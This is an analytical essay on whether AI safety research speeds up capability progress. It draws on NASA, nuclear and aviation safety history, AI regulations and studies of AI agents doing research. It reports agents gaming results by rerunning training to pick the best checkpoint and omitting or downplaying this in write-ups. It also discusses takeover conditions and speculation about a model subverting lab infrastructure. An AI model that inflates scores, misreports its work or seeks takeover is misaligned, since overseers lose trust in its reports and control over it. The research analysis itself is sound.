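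The safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis themselves. They could approve the engineers' work or argue against it in meetings with people who nearly always knew more. While Columbia was in orbit, they attended the meetings about the foam and said very little. Worried engineers emailed one another, but their messages never reached the managers running the mission, who had already decided that the foam was a maintenance problem. A damage briefing that had lasted 40 minutes at a lower level took three minutes at the managers' meeting.

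Before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, reviewers had repeatedly told it that its safety staff lacked independence. After the Challenger explosion in 1986, a presidential commission called the safety system "silent" and recommended an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office that July, more than 16 years before the Columbia accident, but did not give it that authority. The centres' safety staff still got their money from other programmes, an arrangement that Congress's auditors criticised in 1990. A review team found in 1999 that the safety organisation was still not independent enough, and in 2002 a task force proposed giving safety staff one of three "keys" needed for every launch.

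The Board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, verify that each shuttle was ready, and have sole power to grant exceptions. NASA later treated the lack of authority and independence among its safety and engineering staff as an agency-wide problem.

But the Board also criticised NASA for separating system safety from mainstream engineering, leaving it too weak to affect the design. Its preferred model was Naval Reactors, the organisation behind the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The engineers who own the technical requirements there are also responsible for safety, and managers who answer for cost and schedule cannot waive those requirements. The director serves for at least eight years, and senior headquarters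 staff regularly take jobs in the field.

### Regulators with two jobs

Government agencies can have the same conflict. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants. Critics thought it favored promotion over regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished it. Congress gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

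The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was four years old when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident found that the regulator was still influenced by some of the philosophy of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power. Congress had limited the new agency to regulation, but many of its staff and habits came from the old agency.

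In US offshore drilling, the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Interior Department then split the service into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. The presidential commission on the spill supported making safety regulation independent, but it also found that the regulator had lacked money and technical expertise, which restructuring could not provide.

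The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf because they know the aircraft better than a government inspector could. Boeing still pays them, though, and after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that some of these employees had felt undue pressure from the company. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing cited the success of the aircraft's new flight-control system in a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that this happened in an industry known for its safety culture.

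In 2020 Congress kept the delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees do the work, and made it illegal for their managers to interfere. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's own reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation. Some remained because the company could still affect these employees' pay and risk of furlough.

### Why organisations stop noticing a hazard

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to Three Mile Island, argues that disasters are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody planned, and in a tightly coupled system a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards can make matters worse because they add parts. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow thought some famous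 disasters came from serious management failures and were not inevitable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch Challenger despite a few engineers' warnings about the cold. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people see a fault, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to regard the fault as normal. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years before it destroyed Columbia, and each safe landing made the strikes look more like a routine repair issue.

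Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures behind such changes. In his account, an organisation has to avoid bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push to save money and staff push to reduce their workload, so everyday practice drifts towards an accident. People can feel rising costs and tiredness, but they may not know how close they are to an accident until it happens.

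Karlene Roberts and her colleagues studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology for long periods with very few accidents. These organisations treat small irregularities as warnings. They also let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, according to Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that they centralise goals and culture but let people on site make decisions.

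These theories have different implications for merging safety with research. On Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts, a safety manager who shares a launch schedule with the product team will accept slightly more risk with each launch, without ever deciding to lower the standard. That is a good reason to have safety staff report to a separate manager. The high-reliability researchers found safety duties spread throughout an organisation, which supports integration, provided that any engineer can actually stop the work. Perrow's theory gives less reason to expect either arrangement to succeed.

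High-reliability organisations such as a submarine fleet put maintenance ahead of novelty and limit learning by trial and error, whereas a frontier AI lab exists to build things that nobody has built before. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to go beyond these organisations' practices because AI may fail in new ways.

Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to AI and see familiar hazards, including constant rush, safety reviews without a veto, and benchmark scores that developers treat as proof of safety. But they warn against treating culture as a component to install. Appointing an official critic, for example, achieves little if everyone regards the criticism as a formality, and experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent isn't sincere. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Kroll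 and colleagues think the organisation must also agree in advance that certain concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to win the same argument before every launch.

They reject the idea of AI itself as a future catastrophe and focus on systems already in use, so they offer no support for the claim about the time left to solve alignment. But they share part of Ngo's complaint, saying that much of what passes for AI safety, including alignment, red-teaming and filters, confuses safety with better functionality.

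### Whether separation worked

NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia and lost none. That is weaker evidence for the reforms than it sounds. The shuttle had been lost twice in 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68

or about two in three. NASA had also completed 87 missions safely between the two accidents, under the very arrangement that the Board condemned. Serious accidents are usually too rare to show whether a reorganisation made a difference.

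Unmanned rockets fail more often than manned ones, so they provide better data on failure rates. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, checks US Air Force launches from design to countdown and is not under pressure over cost or schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, against 14.6% in the commercial sector, and credited the independent checks with much of this fivefold difference. But the Air Force may also have used better-tested rockets or spent more on each launch. The Board also chose its examples because they had succeeded, so they don't show how many independent safety offices have failed.

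Some independent safety departments have failed. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed for much the same reason. Strict rules are also of limited use if managers can get around them. Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS Scorpion, which was lost in 1968 after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner.

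Independence seems to have helped most where safety staff also had technical knowledge and the power to stop work. NASA's safety staff lacked all three, and the offshore regulator was short of both independence and expertise. An AI lab would repeat part of NASA's mistake if it gave its safety team a separate boss but no access to unreleased models. Google's staff feared this would happen when the company moved them out of DeepMind.

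### Research that creates the hazard it studies

These cases differ from the claim about AI in a more basic way. At NASA, the foam hazard already existed, and a weak check let it through. Nobody accused the safety staff of adding to the hazard. This is good evidence for the worry that mixed organisations release dangerous systems too soon, but it has no bearing on whether safety research itself brings dangerous AI closer.

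Research on dangerous pathogens is a closer parallel. In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to find out whether the virus could cause a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that a laboratory accident, or someone who copied the method, could start the pandemic that the work was meant to help prevent. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 but required a panel outside the funding agency to weigh the risks and benefits of such projects before they were funded. In 2025 it ordered another pause.

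The work was meant to protect people but could still do harm, as some alignment research can, and most of the people at risk had no say in it. The closest match in AI is deliberately creating dangerous models, such as the misaligned ones that the Superalignment team planned to train as tests.

The parallel with virus research is much looser for RLHF. There is no market for a more contagious flu virus, so if virologists hold back, it may be many years before anyone else does the experiment. Many companies wanted better chatbots, so "someone else would have done it" is a stronger defence in AI. A training method that works also soon spreads through the industry, whereas a virus can stay in a secure laboratory. A reviewer can tell from a proposal that an experiment is meant to make a virus more transmissible, but a reviewer of the first RLHF experiments in 2017, which taught agents simple behaviours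 in toy environments, would have had to foresee that the method would later help produce ChatGPT.

The two kinds of hazard also need different safeguards. Pathogen review assesses each experiment before it starts, however independent the researchers are. An independent safety division could still invent another technique that advances capabilities as RLHF did, so a lab worried about the speed-up would need someone to review the safety team's projects for capability gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire could be a starting point, but researchers would be judging their own work unless someone else checked their answers.

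### What current rules require of AI developers

The European Union's main text on internal responsibility is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. It helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may show compliance in other ways. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

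Developers who sign the chapter agree to assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples of such a culture, quoted in Future of Life Institute's (2025) index of company practices, include openly challenging decisions about risk. The Code also describes a structure it presumes to be adequate, in which executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or product development, monitors how they manage those risks. This combines integration with a separate check, somewhat as Naval Reactors does, and is hard to reconcile with giving one person both jobs.

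*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is less specific. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out, but the law does not specify who should be responsible for safety or whom they should report to, and it does not require an independent audit. A company could put safety under its head of research and still comply, as long as it described the arrangement accurately.

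Illinois copied much of this and added an outside check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement unique among the state laws. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out the law's requirements. An auditor could therefore ask whether a safety chief has any real power, as NASA's reviewers repeatedly did. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), companies must also let staff report concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and give directors quarterly summaries.

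The auditor and the developer are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again next year. NASA's safety staff had a similar reason not to upset the shuttle programme. The audit covers compliance with a framework that the developer wrote itself, so a weak framework makes the audit easier to pass.

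Neither state law limits how fast developers may make their models more capable or requires them to check whether their safety research speeds up that progress. A lab could pass every Illinois audit even if its safety team published a technique that sped up capability progress across the field.

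## Tests of AI agents that do alignment research and AI research

Many alignment researchers at the labs hope to hand much of their own work to AI. In the comments under *What just happened?*, Marks describes this plan as a series of AI generations, each of which has to meet two conditions:

1. It does not successfully take over.
2. It is useful enough to secure both conditions for its successor. It must be able to do the research, and it must not sabotage it.

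The second condition is recursive, so each system must also leave its successor fit to prepare the next one. Marks expects the first condition to hold for different reasons as AI improves. Present systems couldn't take over if they tried. Whether later ones do will depend on how well people have protected the world's computers, how good the safeguards around each model are, and whether the model is inclined to try.

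For many generations in a row to meet both conditions, each one must be very likely to meet them. If each generation has a 95% chance, and the risks are independent, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%.

Ngo replied that developers have no solid signal of how close they are to a takeover, so a lab can "just keep pretending your plan is working until the takeover happens". NASA likewise had no solid signal of how close the shuttle's foam strikes were to causing a disaster. Ngo suggests a different test, which is that no system should gain more power for itself than people gain from deploying it, though he admits this is hard to define. He compares a lab to the British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only because the Indians were divided. Copies of one model may find it much easier to unite, and Ngo thinks the consistent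 character Anthropic gives Claude makes this more likely. He guesses that Anthropic has no compelling reason to rule out that Claude has already subverted part of the company's computing infrastructure, but he offers no evidence that it has.

The plan may still work, but a run of successful generations is weak evidence that the next handover will go well. A lab that relies on the plan needs some other reason to expect that.

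### The same skills serve both kinds of research

An agent that can write code, run experiments and judge the results can do so for either alignment or capability research. Epoch AI has divided a frontier lab's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Many such tasks, like finding out why a training run crashed, are the same whatever the run is for.

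This makes automated research the strongest current example of mixing safety and capability work. An automated researcher can help build the next model directly, whereas RLHF could speed up AI only indirectly, by making models easier to use and sell and so attracting money and interest. Ngo calls making models better at alignment research "obviously extremely similar" to making them better at capability research. He finds it easy to imagine that if labs had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they would have invented reasoning models in the process.

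Ngo says that people who defend the work point to situations in which the two skills differ. The most likely difference is in how easily results can be scored. A researcher who wants a model to write better code can run the code, then use thousands of such results to train an agent with reinforcement learning. There is no such score for whether a model would behave well when nobody can check, and a model that hid bad intentions would pass most tests. Marks accepts that AI speeds up work that is hard to score, such as writing an accurate incident report, much less than tasks with checkable answers.

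METR's tests fit this pattern. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. *Automating AI Research* (2026), in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that the longest tasks models complete half the time grew from about four minutes in 2023 to about twelve hours in early 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Skill at these two tasks would especially help alignment, which relies heavily on good evaluations and on arguments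 that nobody can yet test.

Scalable oversight is the obvious way to improve the grading of such work, but Ngo suspects that the difficulty of grading may also be the next big obstacle to capability progress. He expects most of the resulting methods to be good enough to produce training data for current models but not to supervise much stronger ones. If he is right, research meant to help alignment catch up with capability would also speed up capability.

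### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could match a real piece of capability research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used to train AI) and no internet access, and asked for a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced this technique.

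On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But the method slowed training, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods already available to the model. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. This raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will on average beat the typical run by about 1.5 points. Transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described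 their mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or were not new.

Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, but they still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the technique, though its write-up didn't mention doing so. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after a few bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short. So the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

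The skill the agents showed is more useful for capability work, since their goal was to get a higher score from a better training method. Owen and Bye note that a person would have to check everything the agents reported, which would take away much of the time saved. The misleading write-ups matter more for alignment, because a capability team can at least rerun the benchmark, while an alignment team that asks an agent whether a model is hiding something may have little evidence except the agent's report. Marks's second condition requires that report to be honest.

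A newer benchmark of this kind, FrontierML, sets 25 machine-learning research challenges and lets agents design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the benchmark's target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). General research skill of this sort is as useful for capability work as for safety work.

### Answering an open research question

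Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research without a fixed score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers from the original teams grade the results like conference submissions. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further money for computing.

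One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control those characters. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the training data of a model for tabular data. This is close to anomaly detection, which Hendrycks and Mazeika chose as their example of safety work that adds little capability. Both subjects are therefore nearer to safety than to capability, but the study tested judgement about open questions, a skill that is as useful for capability work as for safety work.

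The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They fixed crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents also proposed ideas much like the original researchers'.

The agents failed when they had to decide what to do with those ideas. Each started with its most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was poor. It moved to the next and ended up with the least interesting one. The agent working on characters had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers, some of which the agents ran themselves, found many of the flaws that the human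 experts later found. In response, the agents added caveats but kept the same approach.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. The contrast with Epoch AI's study may be due to the numerical target in that study, which gave agents a score to inflate, but the two studies also used different models. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures of judgement.

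Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The study itself raises a larger uncertainty for alignment, which is that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, poor judgement holds back alignment far more than capability, because an agent that has chosen a bad approach can use benchmark scores to correct itself. If capability also depends on new ideas, as it may have with reasoning models, poor judgement slows both.

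### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most encouraging result for the plan comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The weak model represents people, and the strong one represents a future AI much smarter than they are. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied the same problem, and Leike, who once led that team, is one of the researchers on the Anthropic paper.

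The measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong student could get 80% with perfect supervision. If the student gets 75% after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75 of it.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each started from a vague suggestion and shared their findings on a forum. By Anthropic's account, human researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

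The experiment used small open models. When Anthropic tried the agents' method on Claude Sonnet with its production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was not statistically significant. The agents may have found methods that suited only the small models and the data used in the experiment, which is the usual risk of optimizing hard for one score.

The question came from alignment research, but the agents succeeded by raising a score through repeated experiments, a skill that favours capability research. Kirgis and colleagues accordingly list the study with automatically scored tasks, next to contests to train small models faster. The study does show that alignment researchers can benefit from the same skill when they can measure progress on a problem with a number. It leaves open how many alignment problems they can measure this way without losing what made them hard.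 A method that gets more out of a strong model with poor supervision is also useful to anyone who wants a more capable model.

### Adding speed to the time margin

The two parts of the time margin, T and R, both assume some pace of research, and AI agents change the pace. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of capability research by a and the speed of alignment research by b. Dangerous AI then arrives after T/a years, and alignment takes R/b years. Alignment comes in time only if R/b is no more than T/a, which means

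b/a ≥ R/T

If, at today's pace, dangerous AI is four years away and solving alignment would take five, the ratio of time needed to time left (R/T) is 1.25. For alignment to be solved in time, AI must speed up alignment research at least 1.25 times as much as it speeds up capability research.

| a | b | Years until dangerous AI | Years until alignment | Margin in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
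| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Speeding both up equally doesn't change the outcome, because a and b cancel out. In the second row, alignment still comes too late, although the shortfall shrinks from a year to about ten weeks.

Speeding up alignment and capability research equally can still hurt if some necessary alignment work doesn't get faster. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, and alignment needs four years of research plus three months for people outside the lab to check the solution, however fast the research goes. At today's pace, alignment is ready nine months before dangerous AI. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, dangerous AI arrives in six months, but alignment takes nearly eight, because the checking still takes three. Capability work also has fixed delays, such as building data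 centres, which would give alignment more time.

The timing of AI's help also matters. In the original example, dangerous AI is two years away if capability research immediately doubles in speed. If AI doesn't speed up alignment research in the first year, it must make that research four times faster in the second. A lab that first automates tasks with checkable answers, and plans to automate the rest later with better models, is counting on a very large speedup late in the period.

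### How fast capability is moving

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main findings from the eleven weeks METR spent inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up.

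In the example with T = 4 and R = 5, a further doubling would require b to be at least 2.5. Across METR's range, that minimum would run from about 1.4 to about 3.6. METR's estimate covers one lab and mostly tasks with clear answers, so the true figure for the field could be lower.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. The time margin shrinks just as much whichever cause is larger. But if Tadepalli is right, limits on computing power for research would slow capability progress more than METR's estimate suggests.

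In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

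Cotra compares the effect to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the rest of the world, which no amount of hiring could do. Faster researchers could therefore shorten the chains of serial work that Soares describes, if AI speeds up the difficult steps as well as the coding. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that AI does not yet speed up the difficult steps.

The same model gives alignment researchers one possible advantage. Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of human researchers is what holds alignment back. If alignment depends more on researchers and less on computing power, faster researchers help it more. Suppose that alignment progress grows as researchers' speed to the power 0.8, instead of the 0.5 in Cotra's model. To reach b = 2.5, alignment researchers would need to work only

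2.5^(1/0.8) ≈ 3.1

times as fast, even if capability researchers worked ten times as fast. The 0.8 is invented, and large alignment experiments such as those Superalignment planned would lower it. But on these numbers AI could be three times as useful to capability researchers and the plan could still succeed. Marks is therefore not refuted by the fact that AI helps more with checkable work. The plan depends on how much more, and METR's figure for capability at Anthropic has no published counterpart for alignment.

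### What the labs say about self-improving AI

Owen and Bye point out that leading labs openly say they are building automated AI researchers, and that several have also said self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this, which the company reaches when capability progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

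Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration measures only a. A company could cross it while alignment research was speeding up even more, or stay below it while alignment fell further behind. Adding a measure of b would be hard because somebody would have to judge how much alignment progress was made in a year, and the difficulty of judging that progress is also why alignment is hard to automate.

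OpenAI has a research leader for AI that improves itself. In July 2026, the company advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page safety document for the release does not mention this. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI failed to assess the risk.

Confidentiality also limits outside scrutiny. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, a full public account of how much AI is speeding up research could speed up research elsewhere, but without one, outsiders have to take much of METR's estimate on trust.

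## Surveys and estimates of how much time has been lost

METR's figures show how fast one lab's models are improving, but nobody has measured how much of that pace is due to safety work, at Anthropic or anywhere else. Surveys record what researchers believe about it, and a few people have made rough estimates.

### What researchers told the surveys

In the spring of 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so the survey has no response rate, and researchers who avoid those forums probably missed it. The respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field.

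In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". They also generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Yet they predicted that other alignment researchers would see the two as incompatible.

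AE Studio thinks the respondents believed that capability research was moving too fast for alignment research to add much to capabilities. That may be right, but neither survey statement is about speed. A researcher who thought RLHF had left the world a year less to solve alignment could still disagree with both, if the benefits seemed worth it. More than 60% of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most of them cared how soon advanced AI arrives.

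Survey respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI. AE Studio reports on its website that fewer than one in ten expected current methods to succeed in time. But respondents were more hopeful about significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. These answers are consistent if significant progress is a much lower bar than a solution. The survey came before reasoning models and automated alignment researchers, so opinions may have changed since.

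AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, surveys a much broader group, people who have published in the top AI conferences and journals. Its surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The questions are mainly about when AI will match people, how fast it will progress, and how good or bad the results may be. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In the 2023 survey, which about 15% of invitees completed, respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. Respondents could answer both questions without having an opinion on whether that research speeds up AI.

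### An estimate from safety's share of effort

Christiano's argument that safety work speeds up capability only a little, because so few researchers do it, is easy to turn into a calculation. If the capability output of everyone else is E and that of safety staff is S, then the time lost over Y years is

Y × S / E

Suppose safety staff account for 5% of research effort, and a third of their output adds capability at the usual rate. They would then contribute 1.67 units of capability work to everyone else's 95, or about 1.7% of progress. Over five years, this would bring AI about one month closer.

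All these inputs are invented, and changing them makes a large difference:

| Change to the example | Time lost over five years |
|---|---|
| None | 1 month |
| Progress also depends on computing power, and safety staff have only 1.5% of it | 0.7 months |
| Safety staff are three times as productive as other researchers | 3.2 months |
| Only a quarter of the field affects frontier AI, including all the safety staff | 5 months |
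| Safety staff would otherwise have done only capability work | −2 months |

The second row uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli also uses. In it, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, labour alone matters less than the headcount suggests. This fits another of Christiano's reasons, that each extra person working at the same time adds less than the one before.

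The fourth row comes from a commenter's objection to Christiano that counting all machine-learning researchers is misleading, because most of them pursue local improvements and give little thought to AGI. This seems fair for anyone interested in frontier models, since an improvement in sorting photographs of crops does little to bring dangerous AI closer.

In the last row, the lab would otherwise have hired a capability researcher for the same post. A third of the safety researcher's output still adds capability, but the other two-thirds takes the place of capability work, so safety work delays AI by two months instead of speeding it up. What would have happened without the safety work is therefore the least certain input, because even the direction of the effect depends on it.

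The same commenter thought that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that nearly all science works by making things happen sooner or in a different way, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the commenter's two cases aren't the only possibilities.

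### Estimates from single events

Progress is uneven. Suppose that five years of it consist of 20 breakthroughs worth three months each, and that each breakthrough has a 1 in 60 chance of coming from safety staff. On average, safety staff bring AI one month closer. But there is a 71% chance that they make none of the breakthroughs and don't shorten the timeline at all, and a 29% chance that they make at least one and shorten it by three months or more.

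The share of effort is thus a reasonable basis for a forecast made before anyone knows where the breakthroughs will come from, but a poor one for judging the past. Alignment researchers developed RLHF, so an estimate of the time lost has to start from RLHF and what followed. A single product that brought all AI investment forward by three months would lose as much time as side effects would in 15 years at a rate of one month every five years.

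In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a leader's safety practices. He writes that this works better when a company is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He doesn't say by how much.

Christiano and Habryka did give numbers, in their argument about the rise of chatbots:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time lost | Basis |
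|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | A guess, after accepting that it was like $10 billion of extra investment |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks | The same $10 billion, but aimed more directly at AGI, plus some chance of a much more serious race |
| Habryka | RLHF | At least 4–8 weeks | At least half of ChatGPT's effect |
| Christiano, later | All his work on RLHF and early language models | A few days | His own judgement |

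Habryka and Christiano share a starting point, which allows a rough check of their estimates. If progress is proportional to spending, an extra 2% to 5% for one year, Habryka's figure for 2023, saves 1 to 2.5 weeks, which is within Christiano's range. If spending stays higher by the same percentage for four years, it saves 4 to 10 weeks, and the upper end falls within Habryka's range. They could therefore agree on every fact about 2023 and still differ because they expect spending to stay higher for different lengths of time.

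How long a lead lasts is nearly as uncertain as what would have happened without it. If a three-month lead shrinks by half every year because other constraints take over, less than a week of it is left after four years. If it attracts money that attracts more money, it may grow. Spending data are consistent with either possibility. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's spending is about what Habryka credited to the whole ChatGPT boom. Later money may have made the original $10 billion insignificant, or it may have come only because ChatGPT showed investors what they could earn.

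### Why spillovers matter more when algorithms drive progress

AI improves because developers use more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, reaching a given level of capability would take about a sixth as much training computation after one year.

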